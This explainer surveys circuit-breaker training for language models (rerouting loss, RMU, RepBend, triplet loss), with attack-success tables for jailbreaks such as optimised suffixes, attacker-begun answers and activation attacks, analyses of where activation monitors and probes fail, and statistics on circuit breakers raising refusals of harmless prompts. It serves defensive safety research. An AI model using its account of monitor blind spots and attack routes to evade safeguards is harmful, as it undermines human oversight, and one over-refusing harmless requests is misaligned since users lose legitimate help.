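Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves it able to write the harmful answer, so an attacker needs only a prompt that gets past the refusal. Adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data, often fails against new ones. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model writing bomb-making instructions has to pass through internal states associated with those instructions, whatever the prompt. A developer who disrupts those states does not have to predict the prompt. The length of the answer also helps the defence, since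 the attack has to keep working through every token.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the same harmful content produces similar activations under every attack. Training changes the activations in its examples and others close to them. A model could represent the same instructions differently in another language, or when it gives them in pieces over a long conversation, and only experiments can show how far the disruption extends.

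### The training data

The method uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text, and training should disrupt the activations this text produces in the model. Zou and colleagues created the set by having a language model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any examples that shared too much wording with the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains text that the model should continue to handle as before. It combines ordinary instructional conversations with XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and that models therefore tend to refuse.

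Zou and colleagues trained two openly available models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3 had already learned to refuse harmful requests, which made it harder to produce the activations they wanted to disrupt. When a model with refusal training reads a harmful request, its activations probably reflect the coming refusal, even if the training text goes on to give a harmful answer. Rerouting those activations could damage the refusal and leave the harmful state intact. To avoid this, they deleted the request and kept the answer. The model then reads the harmful answer without a request to refuse, much as it would after an attack had bypassed its refusal training.

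In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 5.8% to 2.5% when the circuit-breaker set included text that gets past refusal. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, hardly changed, going from 8.1 to 8.0.

Llama-3's retain set also included refusals. A refusal follows a harmful request, so its activations may resemble harmful ones closely enough for training to disrupt them too. The model might then answer a dangerous question with gibberish instead of a polite refusal. Leaving the refusals out lowered the average attack success rate to 0.6%, but it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score to 7.7. With the refusals included, Llama-3 should refuse first, and the circuit breaker should act if it starts to comply.

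### The two losses

Each training step takes a batch from both sets and runs it through the original model and the model in training. Let h be an activation in the original model and h′ the activation at the same place in the new one. Zou and colleagues compute one loss on the circuit-breaker examples and another on the retain examples, then add them with changing weights:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

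retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

total = α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + (αt/2T) · retain loss

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α sets the overall scale. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The retain loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two vectors.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the original harmful activation was (1, 0). If training has moved it to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is 0.6, so the rerouting loss is 0.6. At (0, 1), which is at right angles to the original, the loss is 0. At (−1, 0), the opposite direction, the cosine is −1, but ReLU turns this into 0 as well. The rerouting loss is therefore 0 for any direction at least 90 degrees from the original, and gives no incentive to turn the activation further. Length doesn't affect this loss, so (6, 8) has the same loss as (0.6, 0.8). Length does affect the retain loss. If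 a benign activation changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8), it still points the same way, but the retain loss is 5.

Rerouting can also remove the signal that an existing probe depends on. If a probe fitted to the original model had the weights w = (1, 0) and no constant, its score for the harmful activation in the example would fall from 1 to 0.6, then to 0, and then to −1 as the activation turned. The developer would then need to refit the probe.

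The weight on the rerouting loss starts at α and the weight on the retain loss starts at 0, and both reach α/2 by the last step. With α = 10, they are 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training. Training thus begins by breaking the harmful activations and gradually puts more weight on repairing any damage to benign ones. The two losses can still differ in influence when their weights are equal, because the rerouting loss can never exceed 1 while the retain loss has no upper limit.

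Zou and colleagues used α = 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in every layer up to 20, which they found more stable than changing the weights directly. Training ran for 150 steps with batches of 16 examples and took about 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU. The finished model needs no extra computation when people use it.

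Rotating a vector stops an answer because the later layers were trained to work with the original activations and can't turn the unfamiliar ones into a sensible next word. Under attack, the model commonly begins a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless text before giving any useful information.

### The alternative of a fixed target

Rerouting developed from RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, created to make models lose knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Zou was among the researchers on both projects. The first version of RMU, under another name, tried to give the model a beginner's grasp of a subject. It took the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" some topic and "You are an expert at" the same topic, and shifted activations on hazardous text by a multiple of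 that difference. The revised version replaced this with a random direction:

forget loss = ‖h′ − c·u‖²

The vector u has length 1 and only positive entries. The developer draws it at random before training and never changes it. The constant c is usually large, so the loss pushes every hazardous activation towards a single distant point. A retain loss keeps activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values.

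In the two-dimensional example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). The original activation (1, 0) has an RMU loss of 25 + 64 = 89. Moving it to (0, 1) would reduce the rerouting loss to zero but the RMU loss only to 36 + 49 = 85. For the RMU loss to reach zero, the activation has to become ten times longer and point in the direction of u.

RMU worked well for its original purpose. Dang, Pham and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8% for hazardous biology and from 43.5% to 28.8% for cybersecurity. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%, but Li and colleagues found large drops in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects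 closest to the removed knowledge.

Dang and colleagues also explain why pushing activations to a fixed point makes a model produce nonsense. If every token of a hazardous text has nearly the same activation, c·u, the later layers receive almost no information about what the text said. Their output scores become noisy, and the highest score for any next word drops, which Dang and colleagues confirmed on 3,260 hazardous questions. The same reasoning explains why RMU resists attack programs that optimise a suffix. Such a program estimates how the output would change if it swapped one token for another. When the activation stays near c·u whatever the tokens are, this estimate is close to zero and gives the program almost no guidance in choosing swaps. An attack that does not rely on those estimates would avoid this problem.

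RMU was less successful as a circuit breaker. Zou and colleagues found that it needed extensive tuning of the constant, and on Llama-3 the loss failed to converge to a stable low value. On Mistral the loss did converge, and RMU blocked attacks better than rerouting did but harmed the model's conversation more. The table gives the average attack success rate over six attacks and the MT-Bench score for each loss. The third loss pushes activations towards the direction of a new random vector at every step.

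| Loss | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, attack success | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |
| RMU | did not converge | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| New random direction, positive entries | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | 7.4 |
| New random direction, entries centred on zero | did not converge | – | – | – |

Zou and colleagues prefer the rerouting loss because it is stable and balances safety and capability well. On Llama-3 it was clearly the best of the three losses. On Mistral it had the highest attack success rate of the three, so a developer willing to accept a 0.4-point drop on MT-Bench might choose a different loss.

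Dang and colleagues offer a likely reason for the failure on Llama-3. With c fixed at 6.5 in Zephyr, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10, where activations on hazardous text start out shorter than c and grow to that length. In layers 11 to 31, the activations were already longer than c, their length did not change during training, and the loss did not converge. Zou and colleagues applied their losses at layers 10 and 20, so they may have had the same problem. This explanation is uncertain, though, because Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and RMU did converge in their experiments on Mistral. To fix the problem, Dang and colleagues set c to a multiple of each activation's original length.

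Cosine similarity may explain why random directions with positive entries worked and those with entries centred on zero did not. If two long vectors have entries drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average product of two such entries is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3, so the vectors' cosine similarity is about (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75. The targets at successive steps therefore point in roughly the same direction, and training can make steady progress. Long random vectors with entries centred on zero have a cosine similarity near 0, so each step pulls the activation in a direction unrelated to the last.

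Rerouting controlled the model better, but RMU has an advantage for detection because the developer knows in advance which direction hazardous activations should point. Rerouting gives the developer no such reference direction. With RMU, a monitor could measure the cosine similarity between an activation and u, as the trapdoor monitor for image classifiers compared activations with a stored signature. Dang and colleagues found that these similarities clustered near 1 for hazardous text in Zephyr's seventh layer when c was 5 or 10. A usable monitor would also need low similarities on benign text. Researchers have since proposed losses with other targets, and both *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) and *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) use circuit breakers as a baseline.

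### Results against attacks

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, including one with no attack. Several attacks change the wording of the prompt, using hand-written templates, another language model or a program that optimises a suffix. The multilingual attack translates the request. In other attacks, which need more access, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, optimises the input vectors, or alters the activations to suppress refusal. The table compares the original models with their rerouted versions and with R2D2, a Mistral model that other researchers had adversarially trained against optimised suffixes.

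| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompts refined by a language model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translated requests | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Answer begun by the attacker | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
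| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Altered activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 held up well against translated requests and the optimised suffixes it had trained on, but much worse against several other attacks. Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid such uneven protection and trained their own models on no attacks. However, they chose their training settings by testing on ready-made attacks from HarmBench's validation examples, so the attacks were not completely new to the project.

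The averages understate the risk from an attacker who can pick the most effective method, which still succeeded 23.3% of the time against the rerouted Mistral. For Llama-3, four attacks account for most of the original model's failures: the optimised suffix, the answer begun by the attacker, the optimised input vectors and the altered activations. Over the other six conditions, the average fell from 13.3% to 2.4%, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the drop from 38.1% to 3.8% across all conditions. Circuit breakers did worse in later tests with stronger attacks.

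Translated attacks give some evidence on whether circuit breakers disrupt representations of the same harmful content in different languages. On Mistral, attack success fell from 50.7% to 7.4% in Mandarin, but only from 31.2% to 12.8% in Thai. The harmful activations in Thai may have been less like those in the training data, though six languages are too few to establish a pattern.

Circuit breakers barely changed capability on standard tests. Mistral's MT-Bench score went from 7.60 to 7.53, and its average on the Open LLM benchmarks, which cover knowledge and reasoning, stayed at 65.4. Llama-3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench and from 68.8 to 68.3 on the Open LLM benchmarks. R2D2 had fallen to 6.00 on MT-Bench.

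Refusals of harmless requests rose more noticeably. Zou and colleagues tested the models on 500 non-toxic requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, counting gibberish answers as refusals. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% (11 to 31 requests) for Llama-3. R2D2 refused 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 20.6%. The rerouted models were fairly permissive by the standards of early 2024, but refusing an extra 4% of harmless requests would be a serious drawback for a service with millions of users.

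### Cygnet

Zou and colleagues also reported results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Cygnet produced no harmful answers in nine of the ten conditions. In the tenth, optimised input vectors succeeded 7.9% of the time, which brought the average to 0.8%. Zou and colleagues describe this as a reduction of roughly two orders of magnitude, but the drop from 38.1% is closer to a factor of 50. Cygnet also outscored the original Llama-3, with 8.21 on MT-Bench and 71.9 on the Open LLM benchmarks.

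These figures are weak evidence about rerouting itself, because Zou and colleagues did not test Cygnet's components separately. Cygnet's mathematics score also rose from 78.6 to 81.0, and a circuit breaker has no obvious way to cause that. Cygnet was also a commercial product. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* offered it free in a chat window and for a fee to developers, and conceded that no existing model, including Cygnet, could guarantee absolute safety.

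### Images and tool calls

If a model accepts images, attackers can also alter the pixels until it complies with a harmful request. Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which connects an image-reading network to Mistral. They trained only the language model, using the earlier text together with harmful questions and answers about photographs. They then tested it on 133 harmful requests with images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to an eighth of its range and had 1,000 optimisation steps.

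Without an attack, the original model complied with 77.4% of the requests. An instruction to refuse unsafe questions reduced this to 12.0%, and rerouting reduced it to 2.3%. When the images were attacked, the instruction no longer helped. The original model complied with 96.2% of requests with the instruction and 91.0% without it, while the rerouted model complied with 14.3%. The rerouted model's scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within 0.5 points of the original's.

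Circuit breakers do not solve the older problem of adversarial images that cause misclassification, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is not asking for harmful content, so the resulting label would not trigger a circuit breaker. Trapdoors defend against this kind of attack.

The agent experiment used 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, such as sending a convincing email about a fake lottery win. The original Llama-3 complied with 58% of them and the rerouted model with 8%. When the tester forced the answer to begin with a tool call, the rates rose to 82% and 14%. The rerouted model scored slightly higher than the original on a standard test of tool use (76.0 versus 74.8).

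All 100 requests were for openly harmful acts, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. None involved an action that is harmful only in context, such as a payment the user never authorised. Jiao and Anderson found that the direction marking such unsafe actions was almost at right angles to the one marking harmful content, so a circuit breaker trained on harmful text might well miss them. A developer could add examples of these actions to the circuit-breaker set. Zou and colleagues suggest doing this for dishonesty and power-seeking, but they did not try it.

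### Harms outside the training data

To test whether training on one kind of harm protects against others, Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. The Llama-3 models resisted requests from their own training category well. Their protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar those were to the training category. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, generalized better to other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral.

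The result on Llama-3 limits the claim that circuit breakers work against any attack. Developers may not need to predict the prompts, but they still have to predict what kinds of harmful content the model might produce, because the method may not stop a new kind that is unlike anything in the circuit-breaker set. They also need many harmful examples, which is awkward when a subject is so dangerous that few people should be writing about it in that way.

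Circuit breaking is manageable for a single well-defined subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used it to suppress knowledge related to biological threats and compared it with filtering that material out of the training data before the model was first trained. The two approaches did about equally well when testers could see only the model's inputs and outputs, and both had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking was slightly better at lowering scores on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on sentence-completion questions. Filtering held up better, on average, against optimised adversarial text.

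Zou and colleagues also limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. Their claims therefore don't cover attackers who approach their goal gradually over several messages. They also don't cover information that is acceptable for some people but not for others, such as lethal drug doses, which a nurse may have good reason to ask about.

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to extend circuit breakers beyond single-turn conversations by training them on harmful multi-turn ones. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rate of the most effective of three multi-turn attacks from 58.5% to 16.5%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than one percentage point, and the coding score rose slightly.

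The training made the models refuse more harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, like a question about the harmful effects of methamphetamine. Lu and colleagues measured refusals on four collections of such prompts. Llama-3's refusals rose from 8% to 36% on one collection and from about 14% to 52% on another. Mistral's rose from about 4% to 55% on the first. The conversations Lu and colleagues added may be partly responsible, so the rates may differ for the original circuit breakers. But the results show a weakness in how Zou and colleagues measured side effects, since few of their 500 ordinary requests are likely to come close to a forbidden subject.

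Lu and colleagues plotted the activations and found that those for some harmless prompts were mixed in with the harmful ones. Neither loss directly separates the two groups. The rerouting loss compares each harmful activation with its original, and the retain loss does the same for each benign one. If a harmless prompt about methamphetamine starts out close to a harmful one and is missing from the retain set, training is likely to reroute them together. A monitor reading those activations would then also have trouble telling them apart.

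## Can a monitor see when a circuit breaker has fired?

When a circuit breaker fires, the model writes gibberish. A developer would usually rather stop the answer and tell the user why, which requires a signal that the breaker has fired. To look for one, Zou and colleagues started Llama-3-8B's answer with the opening words of a methamphetamine recipe. They ran this text through the original model and the rerouted one and compared their activations.

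At layer 5, the activations stayed much the same. From layer 10, the first layer where training had applied the rerouting loss, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations changed sharply. The rerouted activations also changed in length and often became much longer. Both changes began while the model was still reading the supplied words, so a monitor could have stopped this answer before the model wrote any tokens of its own.

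The breaker doesn't always fire so early. With a slightly altered opening, Mistral-7B's breaker fired only after the model had started writing, as commonly happens under attack. The cosine similarities fell only a little, but the activations in later layers grew much longer. Another opening, for bomb-making instructions, set off the breaker early in both models. The activations clearly grew at layer 20 but hardly at layer 10. Activation length in the later layers therefore seems more dependable than cosine similarity.

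Three harmful openings are enough to show that a breaker can leave a visible trace, but a developer would need a large sample of benign text to count false alarms before setting a threshold.

### What each signal needs in use

The cosine test compares a rerouted activation with the original model's activation for the same text, so the original model has to process every token too. Zou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, so a developer could keep one copy of the weights and switch the adapters off for the second pass. That pass could also stop at the layer being compared, but reading layer 20 of Llama-3's 32 layers would still increase computation by more than half.

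The simplest test measures the length (norm) of the hidden state and needs only the rerouted model and a threshold. But the rerouting loss doesn't depend on length, so the growth in length is a side effect of training, and another training run might produce less of it.

A probe takes little compute to run but needs labelled activations from the rerouted model, and the developer has to choose what the labels mark. Training on harmful and benign texts teaches the probe to detect harm, whether or not the breaker fires. To detect the firing itself, the probe needs examples of broken and normal outputs, which may be easier to label automatically. When Zou and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests, they identified broken answers partly by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A monitor could also use perplexity directly, without access to activations,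 but only after some gibberish has appeared.

Zou and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a system that would use a probe to detect when a circuit breaker fires, then stop the model and show a message that the request is considered harmful. This would spare users the gibberish and give the developer a record of attempted misuse, but it would add little protection, since the breaker has usually ruined the answer by the time the monitor detects the firing.

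A monitor might help more when the circuit breaker only partly works. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* reports that one strong attack on circuit-broken models often succeeds according to HarmBench's classifier, but the answers later degenerate into stuttering. A monitor could cut such an answer short, though perhaps not before the model had produced something useful to the attacker.

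If the breaker never fires, this kind of monitor has nothing to detect. Lu and colleagues trained circuit breakers into a version of Llama-8B that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model still gave harmful answers to 52.8% of HarmBench requests, down only from 55.4%. A monitor that checks whether the breaker has fired would probably have missed most of those answers.

### Stopping the answer without rerouting

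A developer could skip the rerouting and halt the original model whenever a probe detects harm. Zou and colleagues tested this by fitting two probes to the same harmful and benign texts they had used to train the circuit breakers. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The probes read every token of the response, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the final layer in Llama-3. If a probe flagged any token, the system replaced the answer with a refusal.

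To make the comparison fair, they set each probe's threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did. The table gives the resulting attack success rates, with the refusal rates in the last row.

| Test | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, MLP probe | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3, linear probe | Llama-3, MLP probe | Llama-3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
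| No attack | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written templates | 7.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Automatically written prompts (TAP-T) | 27.5% | 26.2% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 18.0% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Optimised input vectors | 16.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Average | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
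| Harmless requests refused | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Without either defence, the averages were 80.6% for Mistral and 32.6% for Llama-3. A probe therefore achieved most of the improvement without changing the model. But rerouting had the lowest average on both models and did best in every row on Llama-3. On Mistral, the MLP probe did better than rerouting against hand-written templates and optimised input vectors.

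The test gave the probes an important advantage, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker did not know about them and did not try to keep their scores low.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of recall. Adding a probe does not change what the original model writes, so any drop in attack success must come from answers the probe stopped. On average, the MLP probe stopped about 82% of Mistral's harmful answers and 79% of Llama-3's. It stopped only about half of the harmful answers that Llama-3 gave without an attack, possibly because those answers were to milder requests.

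False alarms would be a bigger obstacle in practice. The original Llama-3 refused 2.2% of the harmless requests, so the probe added about 4 percentage points to the refusal rate. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful and a monitor had 80% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, only about 2% of the exchanges it flagged would be harmful. Halting the answer at every flag would then be a poor policy.

A developer would also have to fit such a probe to each model separately. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), every probe had an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher on data like its training data, but the best direction differed from model to model. The probe for the instruction-tuned Llama had an AUROC of 1.000 on that model but 0.700 on its base model.

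### Why disruption need not leave a common signature

Rerouting does not guarantee that a monitor can detect a fired breaker. It makes each harmful activation unlike its own earlier value, but a monitor needs harmful activations to have something in common that benign ones lack, and even perfect rerouting may not provide that.

Suppose two harmful texts originally had the activations (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and a benign text had (0, 0, 1). A linear probe with weights (1, 0, 0) gives them scores of 1, 2 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates harmful from benign. Now suppose training moves the harmful activations to (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1) and leaves the benign one unchanged. The rerouting loss is zero because both harmful activations are at right angles to their originals, and the retain loss is zero because the benign activation hasn't moved.

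But the benign activation now lies halfway between the two harmful ones. Any linear probe gives it the average of their scores, so a threshold that flags both harmful texts must also flag the benign one. Training has destroyed a linear signal that was there before. A monitor could still separate the texts by the length of the activations, which is about 1.4 for the harmful ones and 1 for the benign one, or with a nonlinear probe.

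Real training probably makes the monitor's job easier. The same small set of adapter weights has to move every harmful activation, so many of them are likely to move in similar ways. The circuit-breaking loss doesn't require this, though, and *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* points out that it has no mechanism for clustering harmful activations. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* adds a term that pulls unsafe activations towards a shared direction, partly to avoid inconsistent outputs.

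An experiment in *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the worry. Their method pushes Llama-3's activations away from harmful states and towards those of a related harmless answer. When they kept only the push away from harmful states, linear probes became worse at telling harmful response tokens from benign ones.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because their reduced objective keeps pushing past a right angle, where rerouting would stop, and they compared it with their full method rather than with the untrained model. Keeping only the pull towards harmless answers also made the tokens harder to separate. The result still suggests that a developer who wants a readable signal should train for one.

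### Probes fitted to a rerouted model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) later measured detection on a rerouted model in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They ran 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign examples from the original training sets through the Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues had released, then trained an MLP probe to tell harmful response tokens from benign ones. The probe correctly classified 99.9% of the test tokens, compared with 99.7% for a similar probe on the original Llama-3.

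They also plotted the activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The harmful and benign groups were clearly separated in the rerouted model but only marginally in the original. This is a useful experimental finding, but the training objective did not guarantee it, because the loss includes no comparison between harmful and benign activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues nonetheless consider the separation expected, on the grounds that circuit-breaker training places the two groups in orthogonal directions.

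The probe's test data came from the same collections that had trained the circuit breaker, so the 99.9% result is weak evidence of how the probe would do on new kinds of harm. The researchers also split the data at random by token, so neighbouring tokens from one answer could appear in both training and testing, which may have inflated the score. They probed layer 20 of the rerouted model but layer 31 of the original, so the small difference in accuracy between the two may have nothing to do with rerouting.

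A probe with high accuracy per token can also raise false alarms on many answers. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign tokens and its errors were independent, about 18% of benign 200-token answers would contain at least one flag. Real errors tend to occur together, which would lower that figure, and a developer could raise the threshold or average the scores. But a system that halts at the first flagged token, as Zou and colleagues' did, needs far better than 99.9% accuracy per token.

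When Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the probes to harmful answers obtained over several turns of conversation, the probes on both models tended to classify most of the tokens as benign. The circuit breaker had also failed to stop these answers. Zou and colleagues suggest combining rerouting with a probe as two layers of defence, but if both learn from the same examples, they may miss the same attacks.

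### Harmless prompts that set off the breaker

A monitor that detects firing would also flag harmless prompts that trigger the breaker by mistake. Lu and colleagues found that activations for harmless but sensitive prompts were mixed in with those for harmful ones, and tests by other groups suggest that such prompts could cause many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3 on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. The model refused 53.7% of them with circuit breakers and 11.9% without.

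The rate depends heavily on the training data. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, the original Llama-3 complied with 92.0% of another set of harmless prompts, and the published circuit-breaker version complied with 52.4%. A circuit-breaker version that the researchers trained on different data complied with 89.2%. The published version did as well as the original on XSTest, but XSTest had been part of its retain set.

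These refusal rates are only a rough guide to how often the breaker fires by mistake, because some refusals may be ordinary polite ones. Monitors can also confuse the two. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a harmless request for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination", which Qwen3-8B refused. An activation monitor called Latent Guard flagged the request when it read the model's state after the instruction, but not when it read the instruction itself. The later reading seems to have detected the coming refusal rather than any harm in the request.

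For this reason, the paper compares monitors with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, and finds that the monitors do no better. On a rerouted model, the equivalent baseline would count both refusals and visible gibberish. An activation monitor would be worth adding if it caught harmful answers that this baseline missed, without flagging more harmless prompts. Neither Zou et al. nor Bullwinkel et al. compared a monitor with this baseline.

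## How do separation objectives pull harmful and benign states apart?

Rerouting can leave harmful activations scattered or mixed in with benign ones. A separation objective compares the activations of different texts and rewards the model for moving harmful and benign activations apart, and often for gathering the harmful ones together. Both changes should help a monitor, since a simple probe works best when the harmful activations form one group far from the benign ones. But most researchers who used these objectives wanted to block attacks or reduce mistaken refusals, and they seldom tested a monitor.

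### RepBend's four terms

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues proposed RepBend in April 2025, in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. They took the idea from activation steering, which changes a running model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the difference between its activations on safe and unsafe text. RepBend builds such differences into a training loss:

loss = ½‖s′ − s‖ − α‖u′ − u‖ − β · sim(U′) + γ · KL

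Here s and s′ are the original and new activations for safe text, and u and u′ are the corresponding activations for harmful answers. The first term is a retain loss. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as harmful activations move away from their original values. In the third, sim(U′) is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of activations in a batch of responses to harmful requests, which training increases. The last term is a KL penalty that limits how much the model's output changes on safe text.

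The third term's batch contains both refusals and harmful answers. The first term keeps the refusals' activations close to their original values, so the harmful answers' activations have to turn towards them for the two to match. Yousefpour and colleagues intended this, because a model with one refusal-like direction should decline politely instead of producing gibberish. On Llama-3-8B, only 3 of 320 harmful requests led to garbled text.

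The LoRA adapters were trained for 300 steps on Mistral-7B and 450 on Llama-3, with α set to 0.5, β to 0.1 and γ to 0.3. The retain term covers every layer, while the term that pushes harmful activations away starts at layer 20. With β at zero, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded much more often, but any small positive value worked about equally well. Setting γ to zero made the model refuse more harmless prompts, and a large γ made it comply with more harmful requests.

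The table compares RepBend with the published circuit breakers and with circuit breakers that Yousefpour and colleagues trained on their own data. Attack success is averaged over eight kinds of test, and capability over eight benchmarks. The two middle columns show the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model answered in each of two sets.

| Model | Attack success | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered | Capability |
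|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 60.6% | 85.8% | 100.0% | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B, published circuit breakers | 11.7% | 86.2% | 82.0% | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B, retrained circuit breakers | 19.2% | 86.9% | 97.6% | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B, RepBend | 3.2% | 84.9% | 93.6% | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 34.0% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, published circuit breakers | 8.0% | 85.8% | 52.4% | 66.5 |
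| Llama-3-8B, retrained circuit breakers | 8.6% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, RepBend | 3.1% | 84.1% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

RepBend blocked the most attacks on both models but lowered capability by about a point. On Llama-3, its lead over the retrained circuit breakers came entirely from the three attacks that need access to the model's internals, which succeeded 3.3% of the time against RepBend and 18.0% against the circuit breakers. On the other five tests, RepBend and the circuit breakers were about level, at 3.0% and 2.9% respectively. The retrained circuit breakers also answered as many harmless WildJailbreak prompts as RepBend did.

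### A reward with no limit

The rerouting loss no longer moves an activation once it is at right angles to its original value, but RepBend's second term keeps lowering the loss as a harmful activation moves farther away. With α at 0.5, each unit of distance lowers the loss by 0.5, so moving from a distance of 10 to 110 lowers it by 50. The similarity term can change the loss by at most 0.2, because cosine similarity stays between −1 and 1 and β is only 0.1. The retain and KL terms limit how far harmful activations move only when that movement disturbs the model's behaviour on safe text.

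The loss can therefore fall towards minus infinity, as Simko and colleagues point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. A developer has to stop training before the harmful activations move too far, and when to stop depends on the coefficients. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that RepBend is sometimes sensitive to these choices. They searched over five values for each coefficient, as well as several learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps.

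The two groups disagree about how much damage RepBend does. Yousefpour and colleagues found that Llama-3's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell only from 74.5% to 73.0%. Simko and colleagues tested the released RepBend model and found a fall from 75.4% to 49.1%, with some answers breaking down into repeated word fragments. In their tests, its score for written answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. They found no loss in mathematics on Mistral. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain some of the gap, but the model answered a question about counting insects with gibberish, as one would expect if RepBend's push had also affected benign text.

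### The triplet loss

Simko and colleagues replaced the unlimited push with a triplet loss, which earlier researchers had developed for recognising faces. It compares an item, called the anchor, with a positive example that should be close to it and a negative example that should be far away:

loss = ReLU(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

Here d is the distance and m is a margin. Suppose the positive is at distance 0.4, the negative is at 0.9, and the margin is 0.7. The loss is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.2. If training moves the negative out to 1.1, the loss reaches zero, and moving it further away does not lower the loss.

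The method uses one such loss for harmful text and another for benign text:

harmful loss = ReLU(d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m₁)

benign loss = ReLU(d(b′, b) − d(b′, c) + m₂)

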